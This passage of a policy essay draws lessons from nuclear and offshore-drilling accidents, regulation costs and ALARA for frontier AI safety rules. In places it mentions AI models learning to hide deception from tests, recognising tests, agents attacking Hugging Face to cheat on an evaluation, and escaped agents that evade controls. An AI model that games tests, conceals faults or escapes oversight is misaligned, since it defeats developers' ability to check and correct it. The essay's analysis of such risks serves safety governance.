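Physics did not protect the energy industries from surprises, though. The RBMK's design documents gave its void coefficient the wrong sign, and American experts concentrated on the wrong size of leak. Practices such as gradual introduction and independent checks help people deal with surprises, so they are more valuable when prediction is poor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that safety engineers believe companies can often anticipate and avoid catastrophes if they learn from near misses. The five energy accidents support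 this belief, because somebody had seen the danger before each one. The belief is less certain to hold for an ability that no model has yet shown.

### Equipment that changes when engineers test it

Reliability engineers distinguish between evident failures, which operators notice in ordinary use, and hidden ones, which they do not. In MIRI's example, a driver soon notices a flat tyre but may not discover a flat spare until he needs it. The usual remedy for hidden failures is regular testing. If a standby valve breaks λ times a year on average and staff test it every T years, repairing any fault they find, the chance that it is broken at a given moment is roughly:

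λ × T ÷ 2

If a valve breaks on average once in ten years and is tested annually, the chance that it is broken when needed is 1 in 20 (0.1 × 1 ÷ 2). Monthly testing reduces that chance to about 1 in 240.

Frequent testing works for valves because it does not make a faulty valve more likely to pass. Training an AI model to pass a test for deception may make a deceptive model more likely to pass, since the training can also reward deception that the test does not catch. The engineer writing for MIRI describes this as turning evident failures into hidden ones. More testing could then make the problem worse.

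This weakens any lesson that depends on taking a clean test record as proof of reliability. It matters much less for safeguards that do not depend on the model's good behaviour, such as cutting a test environment's connection to the internet. Nuclear security may be a better guide here than nuclear safety, because plants already plan for a dishonest employee who knows how the alarms work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test were more like that employee than like faulty equipment.

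*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) uses the history of reactor design to argue that developers should build good values into a model throughout training instead of correcting it afterwards. Early reactors had inherent weaknesses that engineers kept in check with added safety devices, and Chernobyl showed that such devices can fail.

Building safety into a model through training is a sensible aim, but the comparison with reactors oversimplifies their history. Reactors in which boiling weakens the chain reaction were in use long before Chernobyl, and reactors of that kind melted down at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Engineers can also measure how boiling affects a reactor's chain reaction (its void coefficient), whereas nobody has an equally dependable measure of a model's values. Developers would therefore still need external safeguards, even with better training.

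### Copies, replacements and many uses

A regulator can close a dangerous reactor, and it will stay in one place, but nobody can recall all the copies of a model's weights once someone steals or publishes them. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's guardrails by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on data of their choice.

Critics often object that software is too intangible to regulate as governments regulate nuclear material. Belfield replies that only the finished model is intangible, while training requires enormous buildings full of equipment. He is right about training, but running a copy of the model takes far less equipment, so lessons about containment buildings, recalls and forced closures are of little use once the weights have spread. This makes the lessons about inspecting and guarding the place where a company keeps the weights more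 urgent.

Replacing AI models quickly mostly affects failure statistics. Reactors run for decades, so a report on a faulty valve can help other plants with the same valve for years. Developers replace models within months, and a failure rate measured on one model may be wrong for the next. INPO's two-year inspection cycle would miss some models entirely. But several of the failures of 2026 involved test environments, password systems, alarm procedures and managers, which last longer than any one model, so reports on those failures will stay useful.

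AI is also a general-purpose technology. A power reactor has one main product and one main outcome to avoid, but the same AI model may write software, advise patients and draft letters, each with a different worst outcome. Feakins and colleagues therefore say that frontier AI meets a standard definition of a safety-critical system in some settings. AI Frontiers would leave most oversight to bodies already responsible for particular uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

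That is a good argument against expecting one safety case to cover everything a model might do. But neither a drug regulator nor an aviation body would have been responsible for preventing the breach at Hugging Face, which began in a developer's own test, mostly with an unreleased model. Preventing accidents of that kind would still require rules for the developer itself.

### Harm without a known limit

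The Macondo well spilled about 134 million gallons (roughly 500 million litres) of oil, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. The damage was immense, but most of it was in one region. Chernobyl's fallout crossed national borders, but the accident could not have threatened humanity as a whole. Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025), in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, point out that most human projects can do only limited damage, and that the people in charge can estimate those limits reasonably well. A bridge collapse, for example, will not kill a billion people. Leading AI developers, by contrast, talk of possible human extinction, and experts disagree about how seriously to take that risk.

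The missing limit makes ordinary risk targets hard to apply. In the ExxonMobil engineer's rough estimate, the largest single risk that a well-run refinery routinely accepts is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. For an accident that killed all eight billion people on Earth to have the same average toll, its yearly probability would have to be:

1 ÷ (10,000 × 8,000,000,000) = 1 in 80 trillion

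No test or operating record could support such a figure. He cites a 2023 survey of AI experts whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The experts had to rely on arguments because there are no failures to count, and they were estimating the risk from the whole field, not from one company in one year. But their estimates are so far from the refinery's standard that even large errors would leave a very large gap.

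The energy industries made many of their greatest reforms after disasters. AI developers cannot safely count on doing the same, because the worst AI accident might not leave enough people and institutions to carry out reforms. They can still learn from smaller accidents, and every AI accident so far has been limited in its effects.

### Is drilling the closer comparison?

*Changing Business as Usual* contrasts American nuclear power with oil drilling. Nuclear power has a limited number of fixed sites, a few well-known designs and detailed regulation. Drilling companies move from place to place, adopt new technology as they go, and range from global giants to small independents. They worry that inspectors from rival companies would see their trade secrets, and that cooperating on safety could expose them to antitrust claims. Except for the small independents, this description of drilling companies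 also fits frontier AI developers fairly well.

Drillers also discover part of the hazard as they drill. At Macondo the crew had to use lighter mud than planned, which the US National Academies took as a sign that pressures in part of the well were much lower than expected. Below about 5,500 metres, the mud had to be heavy enough to hold back the oil and gas but light enough not to crack the rock, which left only a narrow range of safe densities. A developer that discovers a model's abilities during training is in a similar position, except that it can return to an earlier saved version of the model, while a driller cannot undo damage to the rock.

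No oil company does all its own drilling work, so it can become unclear which company is responsible for what. In 2009 the Montara well off Australia leaked for more than two months after its cement seal failed. The official inquiry did not blame Halliburton, the cementing contractor, because the well's operator had overall control and expected Halliburton only to follow instructions. AI developers also rely on other companies for computing power or outside testing, and each company may assume that another is checking the whole system.

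Time pressure played a part at Macondo too. The presidential commission found that the companies, without fully appreciating the risks, made a series of decisions that saved time and money. People on the rig often knew only their own part of the job. The industry had also had smaller warnings. From 1996 to 2009, it reported 79 losses of well control in the Gulf of Mexico, none of which led to a major spill.

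The containment systems that oil companies planned after the Macondo spill were suited to another blowout like it, but not to one in which the rig collapsed on top of the well, as had happened in the Gulf in 1979. They were also designed for depths of up to 10,000 feet (about 3,000 metres), although companies could already drill deeper. Insurance Journal's *5 Years After Gulf Oil Spill* (2015) reported critics' complaints that companies were again moving into riskier depths without matching safety measures. AI developers would make the same mistake if they protected their test environments only against a repeat of the Hugging Face attack.

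Drilling is the closer comparison for how companies behave, though an oil reservoir cannot copy itself or get around a safeguard, as an advanced AI might. Nuclear power has more to teach about oversight, and the commission looked to INPO for ways to reform drilling. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) also likened the offshore industry's task to the one nuclear power had faced, despite significant differences. A fragmented industry can become more cohesive, since reactor owners also reportedly acted in isolation before Three Mile Island.

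### Hatz's review and its critics

Hatz has made the most systematic survey of the lessons researchers draw from nuclear history for AI. She searched two large scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language writing, and selected 43 works. Each had to be mainly about AI risk or governance, examine a nuclear case or theory in some depth, and make recommendations about AI.

Hatz sorted the 43 into four groups: the early history of nuclear technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last group is mainly about preventing accidents at companies, and much of it also draws on aviation, medicines and finance. Its typical recommendations are to set limits on acceptable risk in advance and to create an outside regulator with technical expertise. Hatz calls this group "quite optimistic" about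 adapting proven methods to AI.

That optimism is the researchers' opinion, since nobody has yet measured whether their proposals work. Her selection rules also favoured people who had found something useful in nuclear history, because they would have excluded a critic who dismissed the comparison without studying a nuclear case.

Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two things are not very similar, because it can supply concepts, help people avoid policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In her view, discovering that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a lesson. This is a reasonable argument for studying nuclear history but a weak one for copying nuclear policy. If the analogy counts as useful whether or not a policy transfers, knowing that it is useful does not help a legislator decide which policies to adopt.

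Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities between AI and nuclear weapons and ten differences, and they think the differences matter more. Most of the similarities concern war or rivalry between states, not accidents. One of the differences is that AI "isn't highly regulated", but governments chose that, so it cannot be a reason against regulating AI. Klyman and Piliero also want developers to carry out rigorous risk assessments in secure facilities before release, on the model of dangerous biological research, which is largely consistent with nuclear regulation.

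AI Frontiers also argues against using non-proliferation as a model. It says that even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI grows gradually. That difference has no bearing on whether a developer should report an escaped agent. Its objections that AI is general-purpose and easy to copy do matter for safety, for the reasons already given.

Accidents like Chernobyl are evidence that owners need independent regulators, whether the owner is a government or a company. The state owned Chernobyl and also ran the institutions that failed to correct its design. *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*, a September 2026 commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that nuclear technology was easier to control because states developed it, and that accidents happened anyway. This suggests that regulation would do little for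 AI safety, but the argument mixes control of weapons with prevention of accidents.

### Which lessons transfer

Lessons about people and organisations transfer best to AI. Most of the misleading lessons assume that a hazard stays in one place or does not react to its safeguards.

| Lesson from energy | Use for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report near misses and tell other companies | Transfers | A failed barrier is worth reporting whatever the technology, and other developers may use similar safeguards |
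| Give every warning an owner and a deadline | Transfers | Warnings get lost because of how people organise their work |
| Protect staff who object or stop a job | Transfers | Commercial pressure discourages objections in any industry |
| Separate the regulator from those who promote the industry | Transfers | The conflict of interest does not depend on the technology |
| Use safeguards that fail in different ways | Transfers | Similar models can share blind spots, as similar pumps share faults |
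| Have companies inspect one another | Needs changing | Developers are direct rivals with secrets to protect, and a two-year cycle is too slow |
| Make companies share the cost of a disaster | Needs changing | There are few companies to share it, and strangers may cause harm with a copied model |
| Calculate risk from failure rates | Needs changing | Developers can measure how often safeguards fail, but must do so again for each new model |
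| Require a safety case before operation | Needs changing | One model has many uses, and the case must allow for a model that evades controls |
| Trust equipment with a long record of passing tests | Misleads | A model may recognise a test, and training can teach it to hide a fault |
| Rely on containment or closure as the last barrier | Misleads | Nobody can contain or switch off every copy of a published or stolen model |
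| Reform after the first great disaster | Misleads | The worst accident may leave no chance to recover |
| Prevent accidents by controlling materials, as with uranium | Misleads | Chip controls affect who can train a model, not whether a permitted developer is careful |

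## What safety rules cost the nuclear industry and the public

Some critics of regulation argue that safety rules made reactors so expensive that the public went on burning coal, which kills far more people than nuclear power. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen blamed excessive caution for holding back civilian nuclear power and called this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. For similar reasons, he opposes slowing AI.

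### The case against the rules

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, compared construction costs in seven countries that had built 58% of the world's power reactors. At first, costs fell quickly and construction accelerated, but in the late 1960s and 1970s costs began to climb and construction stalled. Lang calculated that if the early trends had continued, reactors would now cost about a tenth as much. The extra nuclear power could have replaced enough coal and gas to prevent up to 9.5 million deaths.

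In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), the engineer Jack Devanney argued that regulators have every reason to ask for more protection, because they are blamed for accidents but get no credit for cheap electricity. American rules also required companies to keep radiation as low as was reasonable. He argued that "reasonable" in practice meant whatever the industry could afford, so any saving gave regulators room to demand more.

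Lang's maximum is hard to believe. Few industries sustain their earliest rate of improvement for half a century, and the early prices were misleading. The first reactors were small, costly demonstration plants, and manufacturers sold several of the next ones at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. But even a tenth of his maximum would be nearly a million deaths, so it matters how much of the rise in costs was due to safety rules.

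### What reactors cost to build

Koomey and Hultman (2007), in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, calculated the cost of electricity from each of 99 American reactors, including construction, interest, fuel and maintenance. Electricity from the most expensive plants cost several times as much as electricity from the cheapest. They concluded that cost forecasts for new reactors needed special justification if they were far below the historical median. The causes of these costs cannot be determined from their figures alone.

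In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compared 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. They used overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. They found that costs rose much more slowly in most of the other countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea, and concluded that nothing about nuclear technology makes rising costs inevitable. This helps the case against American rules, since companies elsewhere built similar reactors without the same increase.

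Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that overnight costs leave out interest and that the comparison ignored problems with the French data. They also thought it misleading to include early experimental and demonstration reactors, which were expensive for their size and so make later costs look better by comparison.

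The objection about interest is the most important because interest is how delay costs money. If a company spends an amount C evenly over T years and pays interest at rate r, it owes this much when the plant is finished:

total = C × (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

At 10% interest, a plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion costs about $1.37 billion if it takes six years to build and $1.93 billion if it takes twelve. Overnight cost excludes interest, which makes it a fair way to compare builders in countries with different interest rates, but it also leaves out much of the cost that a slow regulator or a badly run site can add.

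### Before and after Three Mile Island

The cost of building American reactors began rising before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. According to data from Ted Nordhaus's team, overnight cost rose by about 23% a year among the 48 reactors that companies started from 1967 to 1972 and finished before the accident. It rose by 5 to 10% a year among the 51 that were still unfinished, though from a higher starting point, and the most expensive of these cost far more than any earlier reactor. Nordhaus himself put most of the blame on the reaction to the accident. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, he wrote that delays increased dramatically afterward and the costs of unfinished plants "went through the roof".

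Charles Komanoff, an energy economist, found in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that the cost of a unit of nuclear capacity rose 142% after inflation between plants finished in 1971 and those finished in 1978. The cost of coal plants rose 68% in the same years.

American utilities' reactor orders had also collapsed, from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978, and utilities later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Electricity demand grew much more slowly after the oil crisis, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a ten-year project. According to Environmental Protection's *Reactors Cost More than Efficiency, Renewables* (2009), Mark Cooper, a critic of nuclear power, found that cost estimates eventually rose sevenfold during the boom of the 1960s and 1970s, and that companies abandoned half the reactors they had planned.

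These dates show that the response to Three Mile Island didn't start the decline, but earlier regulation could have. The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor were already adding requirements in the early 1970s, and a 1971 court ruling made them review environmental effects much more thoroughly. Komanoff thought regulation caused much of the increase. In his view, regulators were trying to keep the total risk from growing as the number of reactors grew, so each plant had to be safer than the last.

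### How much of the increase came from safety rules

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the increase in construction costs by cause, using five decades of American cost data and a model that calculates a plant's cost from its materials, labour and equipment. MIT News reports that later plants based on an existing design cost more than the first. Van Doren writes in *Nuclear Power* that, for the 107 plants begun from 1967 to 1978, costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled.

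Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half of the increase in construction costs from 1976 to 1987 to "soft" costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as engineering services and supervision of workers. They could link only about 30% of the total increase to safety requirements. The containment building more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, partly because of safety rules but also because workers were installing steel and concrete more slowly. Labour productivity at recent plants was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected. Crews often stood idle because tools or materials had not arrived or another crew was in the way.

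The 30% figure is probably too low as a measure of regulation's full effect, since a new rule can also create work for supervisors and leave crews waiting for revised drawings. But poor management can cause the same problems even when the rules don't change. The Zimmer plant in Ohio was almost complete when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped work in 1982 because the plant's owner could not show that the welding and other construction were sound. The owner turned it into a coal plant. Safety rules contributed to that loss, but they are meant to prevent reactors with doubtful welds.

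### Why changing rules cost more than strict ones

A company that knows about a strict rule in advance can design the plant to meet it and buy the right equipment the first time. If regulators impose the rule during construction, engineers have to redo their calculations and workers may have to tear out finished pipes and cables. Meanwhile, the company pays interest on the money it has already borrowed.

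Suppose the $1 billion plant needs $50 million of additional safety equipment. If the company knows from the start, the equipment adds about $70 million to the final bill, including interest. If it finds out when the plant is nearly finished, it might spend another $50 million to remove and rebuild finished work, and open two years late. Two more years of interest on a debt of $1.37 billion add about $300 million, which brings the total for the same equipment to about $400 million.

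American builders were especially exposed to this because they often began work before the design was complete. They had also moved to much larger reactors before they had much experience running smaller ones. Some new rules therefore came about because engineers discovered real problems late. After the Browns Ferry fire, for instance, regulators could hardly have let companies keep running backup cables side by side.

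The owner of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island expected in the 1960s to spend less than $100 million on it and eventually spent more than $5 billion. Design changes and defective diesel generators drove up the cost. After Three Mile Island, plants also needed workable emergency plans, and in 1983 the surrounding county refused to take part in one because it did not believe people could get off the island in time. The plant was finished but never went into commercial operation, and the public's loss of confidence made the whole investment worthless.

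The NRC later tried to make its demands more predictable. Since 1985 its staff have had to show that most new requirements for existing plants would improve safety substantially and be worth the cost, unless the change is needed for basic protection. In 1989 it introduced a licence that settles most design questions before construction starts. Two reactors built under this licence from 2012, at Georgia's Vogtle plant, still finished about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. A late rule on aircraft crashes had forced a redesign of the outer building, but most of the trouble came from unfinished engineering and badly made components. Stable rules are evidently not enough to keep a badly run project on time and within budget.

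### Deaths from using other fuels

The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They multiplied the electricity that reactors had produced by the deaths that other fuels would have caused per terawatt-hour (TWh), using European estimates of about 28.7 for coal and 2.8 for gas. At those rates, replacing a large reactor's 8 TWh a year with coal would cause about 230 deaths a year, and replacing it with gas would cause about 23.

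The total depends heavily on their assumption that coal would have replaced about 95% of the nuclear power. If gas had replaced all of it, the same factors would give fewer than 200,000 prevented deaths. They also applied one set of factors to the whole world for four decades, although the harm from a coal plant depends on its filters and on how many people live downwind. Nuclear power looks much safer than fossil fuels under any of these assumptions. But the 1.84 million figure counts deaths that existing reactors prevented while operating under safety rules, so it does not measure the harm those rules did.

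Germany decided after Fukushima to close all its reactors, and by 2017 it had shut 10 of 17. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate which ones would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In the 2019 version of their paper, they estimated that the additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In the version published in 2022, they put the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from those deaths. They assumed that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power without the phase-out. If the closures encouraged some of that construction, the true cost was lower.

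As Japan's reactors closed after Fukushima, power companies imported more fuel, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. People used less electricity, which in very cold weather meant less heating. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that this caused at least 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of the population. If the rest of the country reacted in the same way, the total would be about 4,500. The estimate leaves out air pollution, and it relies on separating the effect of prices from everything else that changed after the disaster.

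The German and Japanese deaths followed a political reaction to an accident, though they are often cited as an argument against safety regulation. Stricter regulation of TEPCO before 2011 might have prevented many of these deaths.

### As low as reasonably achievable

The rule Devanney objected to is ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable". American plants must keep radiation doses below fixed limits and then reduce them further where that is reasonable. The limits are 100 millirems a year for the public and 5,000 for workers. A millirem is a thousandth of a rem, a unit of dose that accounts for how harmful the radiation is. A chest X-ray gives about 10 millirems.

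ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, in which the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. At about 0.0005 fatal cancers per rem, someone who received the public limit every year for 70 years would have an added risk of:

0.1 rem × 70 × 0.0005 = 0.0035, or 0.35 percentage points

Pappas (2026) reports in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that the NRC also found that the lifetime risk of dying of cancer would rise from 20% to 20.35%. Population studies cannot reliably detect such a small increase, because smoking, diet and chance affect cancer rates much more.

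If every dose carries some risk, there is always a further reduction to make. In principle, ALARA stops requiring reductions when they cost too much. The NRC values each rem avoided at about $5,200, which at the same risk per rem is roughly $10 million for each death prevented. In its 2026 proposal to drop ALARA, however, the NRC found that many companies spend far more than that, and that rules have often been applied "without a reasonable stopping point". Companies fear penalties, which they face only for doing too little. INPO also compares plants by the total dose their workers receive, so some of the pressure to reduce doses comes from the industry itself.

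In 2021, the NRC rejected petitions to abandon ALARA, explaining that compliance did not require the lowest possible dose. It later reopened the question because of Executive Order 14300. The commission decided to keep the linear model because no alternative had enough scientific support, but it proposed replacing ALARA with a "graded approach" that requires more precautions as doses approach the limits.

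| | Current rules | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Public limit, millirems a year | 100 | 100, with exceptions case by case |
| Worker limit, millirems a year | 5,000 | 5,000, but higher in some years under a multi-year cap |
| Public doses below the limit | Reduce as far as reasonable | No further reduction below 25; weigh costs and benefits from 25 to 100 |
| Target for releases in waste water | 3 | 25 |
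| Target for releases to the air | 10 | 25 |

The chairman, Ho Nieh, said the commission was only "removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal*). Caution can also do harm. Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave the example of a worker whose respirator and protective suit slow him down and expose him to heat stress, which may be worse than a small dose of radiation.

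Higley nevertheless objected to keeping the 5,000-millirem limit for workers without ALARA. International experts recommend an average of 2,000, and the NRC had previously seen no need to adopt that figure because actual doses were well below it. ALARA helped keep them low. David Richardson, a radiation epidemiologist quoted by Pappas, calculated that receiving the maximum every year of a career would add 20 percentage points to a worker's lifetime risk of cancer. The NRC expects doses to remain far below the limits, partly because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. That is plausible for established plants with long-standing habits, but less certain for new companies.

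Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists wanted the commission to keep and improve ALARA. The American Institute of Physics reports that he also criticised how the commission was rewriting its rules. Senator Patty Murray asked for more time for public comment, but Nieh (2026) replied that 45 days were enough. The schedule published by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists the final rule for 17 February 2027.

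The NRC estimates that dropping ALARA and making the related changes would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. Even if all the savings went to the country's roughly 95 reactors, they would amount to little more than one cent per megawatt-hour. The estimate leaves out benefits the commission could not quantify, such as simpler designs for new reactors. But the estimated savings are so small that ALARA can hardly be the main reason nuclear power became expensive. Devanney's argument would have to rest on rules for preventing accidents, which affect far more of a plant's equipment.

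### What this means for AI rules

If over-regulation is the main lesson, AI regulators should count the people a delayed system would have helped. The loss depends on what those people use in the meantime. A region without a reactor might burn coal for 40 years. If a safety review holds up an AI model for three months, most customers keep using the previous model and lose three months of improvement. A law that banned AI from medical diagnosis would be much closer to the nuclear case. Requirements to report escaped agents or isolate test environments would have little effect on patients' access to AI diagnosis.

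Those who worry more about accidents can point to the Onagawa nuclear plant, which survived the 2011 tsunami but did not restart a reactor until 2024. Japan's public and regulators no longer trusted the industry, and Onagawa's good record did not exempt it. Similarly, after a disaster caused by one developer's agents, hospitals might have to stop using another developer's diagnostic model. People who care about the benefits of AI therefore have their own reason to want to prevent accidents.

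Both sides have reason to dislike rules that keep changing, but some changes are much less disruptive than others. California's panel proposed a much shorter deadline for incident reports before the law was a year old, but nobody would have to rebuild anything to comply. A new requirement for how to train a model could waste months of computing if it took effect in the middle of a training run. Legislators could apply such requirements only to runs that start after a fixed date, with an exception for serious dangers, as in the NRC's rule for existing plants.

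Regulators should also say how much safety is enough. The European code's call for "state of the art" risk modelling is as open-ended as ALARA. AI also has no equivalent of the rem, a measure of radiation dose that regulators can roughly convert into deaths. But they can still set numerical requirements for things developers can measure, such as how quickly staff must cut off an escaped agent. Companies would then know when they had complied, though some would stop improving once they met the requirements.

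## When to invest in safety

Safety equipment for a reactor can cost several times as much if the builders learn late that they need it, which is a good reason to invest in safety early. But engineers know least about a technology's accidents at the start, so early spending may protect against the wrong ones. The energy industries have made both mistakes, investing too late and protecting against the wrong accidents.

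### How light water became the standard

More than four fifths of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and slow neutrons. According to Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the 1950s, and light-water reactors came to dominate instead largely because of factors outside the technology.

In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan traced the dominance of light-water reactors to the US Navy, which wanted a compact reactor for submarines and paid to develop a light-water one. The first large American civilian station, opened in 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, adapted a naval design. By the time rival types were ready for the market, light water was too far ahead for them to catch up. Cowan attributed this to increasing returns, because each reactor a company builds makes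 the next of the same type cheaper and more familiar.

A worse design can win this way. Suppose that design A costs 100 at first and design B costs 90, and that each design's cost falls by 10% whenever the number built doubles. If a navy has already paid for three doublings of A, A now costs 73 (100 × 0.9³). A utility that wants one reactor will buy A, which adds to the experience of building A. B would cost only 66 after three doublings, but no single buyer has a reason to pay for those doublings.

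A light-water reactor's compact core suits a submarine, but it produces a lot of heat in a small space and can begin to melt within hours if cooling fails. Some gas-cooled designs produce about a thirtieth as much heat per litre of core. In 2023 engineers at Shidaowan in China cut the forced cooling to two reactors of this kind, and the decay heat escaped through the walls without any emergency system. But each reactor produced only 200 MW of heat, about a fifteenth as much as a large light-water reactor, so a utility would need many more of them.

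The nuclear industry committed itself to light-water reactors before it had comparable experience with other types, so nobody can say whether it passed over the best design. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents. That claim is too strong, because the new light-water reactors at Vogtle can cool their cores for three days without pumps or outside electricity. The alternatives also had dangers, since Windscale and Chernobyl both had graphite cores.

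### Testing the emergency cooling too late

American utilities also committed to reactors before anyone had properly tested whether emergency cooling would work. The Atomic Energy Commission's own advisory committee had urged realistic tests for years. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter from the 1970s that sympathises with the agency's critics, reports that from 1965 to 1968 the agency diverted or left unspent $12 million, or 8.5%, of its reactor safety research money. That implies a total of about $140 million over four years, while utilities were investing tens of billions of dollars in reactors.

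When the small tests in Idaho failed in late 1970, the agency was in a difficult position because strict standards might have forced plants to run at lower power or make major changes. Within weeks, a task force instead drew up interim standards that every reactor operating or awaiting a licence could meet. The commissioners adopted them in June 1971.

The standards assumed that fuel rods would keep their shape as they heated up. Researchers at Oak Ridge, a government laboratory in Tennessee, had found that rods swelled, buckled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit below the permitted peak. Swollen rods can block the channels that emergency water flows through. The agency cancelled funding for these experiments the same month it adopted the standards.

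The public hearings opened in January 1972. According to Ford and Kendall (1974), who supplied the critics' technical arguments, the participants were the agency's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, 18 utilities and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups. P. L. Rittenhouse, the metallurgist whose experiments the agency had stopped, read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his doubts. Robert Colmar, a member of the agency's staff, thought reactors should run at reduced power until better experiments were available, and called the standards "a triumph of hope over reason". His superior, Morris Rosen, had also objected before the standards came out, and that January the agency moved him to an advisory post.

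In December 1973 the agency tightened the standards, lowering the permitted peak temperature of the metal tubes that hold the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). It had refused to shut or slow down 20 plants over the interim standards, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1975, according to ELR's *Nader v. NRC* (1975).

The larger tests that the critics wanted, using real nuclear fuel, did not begin until December 1978, in Idaho. The emergency water cooled the fuel better than assumed in the official calculations, and in 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let companies use more realistic calculations. The critics had been right that the agency lacked evidence, but the emergency cooling worked better than they had feared. A few million dollars spent on experiments in the 1960s could have settled much of the argument before the reactors were built.

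### Paying after the accident

The accident at Three Mile Island began three months after that first test. The commission then ordered retrofits, which are safety changes to a system already built or in use. Every plant had to install a direct indicator of whether its relief valves were open, and pressurised-water plants needed an instrument to show how close the cooling water was to boiling. Owners also had to put an engineering adviser on each shift and build emergency centres.

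Many of these measures are simple to include at the design stage. In a finished plant, workers may have to fit them into crowded and sometimes radioactive rooms while the reactor is shut down and earning nothing. At Three Mile Island, the undamaged first reactor stayed closed until October 1985. Sending operators a written instruction in 1978 would have cost almost nothing, while cleaning up the damaged second reactor took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

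TEPCO's engineers told managers in 2008 that a sea wall for Fukushima Daiichi would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. By 2023 the Japanese government put the cost of the accident, including compensation and clean-up, at 23.4 trillion yen, nearly 470 times the cost of a 50 billion yen wall. Other owners paid as well. Tohoku Electric spent more than 500 billion yen on safety work at Onagawa, which had survived the tsunami, before it restarted a reactor there.

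The ratio of 470 exaggerates the case for the wall because it comes from the one plant where the feared event happened. Japan's Supreme Court also doubted that such a wall would have held back the water. A wall begun in 2008 would have been unfinished in March 2011, so TEPCO would have had to start soon after the government panel's warning in 2002.

### The case for waiting

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the general problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

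The emergency-cooling dispute also illustrates the first half of the dilemma. Both sides spent most of two years arguing about the rupture of a large pipe, but the leak at Three Mile Island in 1979 was small. If the agency had responded to the hearings by making every owner install much larger pumps, the operators that day could have switched those off too.

Some hazards show up only in operation. In 1974 inspectors began to find cracks in the steel pipes of boiling-water reactors, caused by a combination of stress, oxygen in the water and the effects of welding. Owners eventually replaced many of the pipes with ones made of a more resistant steel. This was expensive, but engineers in 1965 would not have known which steel to choose.

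Delaying an investment in safety makes sense only if somebody uses the time to learn and an accident in the meantime would be bearable. TEPCO's managers met neither condition well. They asked for more study but were slow to act on what they already knew, and they risked a loss far greater than the company could pay.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be mistakes, since nobody can predict well enough to get everything right at the start. A portable generator on a hill is a good example because it costs little, helps in many kinds of accident and is easy to move.

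### A worked example

A simple model with invented numbers can show when early spending on safety is worthwhile. A safety measure costs C now, or m times C if the owner adds it later. It has a probability q of being the right measure. If it is, it removes a yearly probability p of an accident that would cause a loss L. The owner can wait T years to find out whether it is the right measure.

An owner who acts now pays C, whatever happens. An owner who waits pays nothing if the measure turns out to be useless. If it turns out to be right, he pays mC and has also run the risk of the accident for T years, which costs pTL on average. The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

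q × (mC + pTL)

Acting now is cheaper if this is more than C. Dividing by C gives the condition:

q × (m + pTL ÷ C) > 1

Let C = 1, m = 5, q = 0.15, p = 0.01 and T = 3. The value of m is close to the ratio between late and early costs in the earlier example of a $1 billion reactor ($400 million to $70 million). If the accident would cost 50 times as much as the measure, the left-hand side is:

0.15 × (5 + 0.01 × 3 × 50) = 0.15 × 6.5 = 0.975

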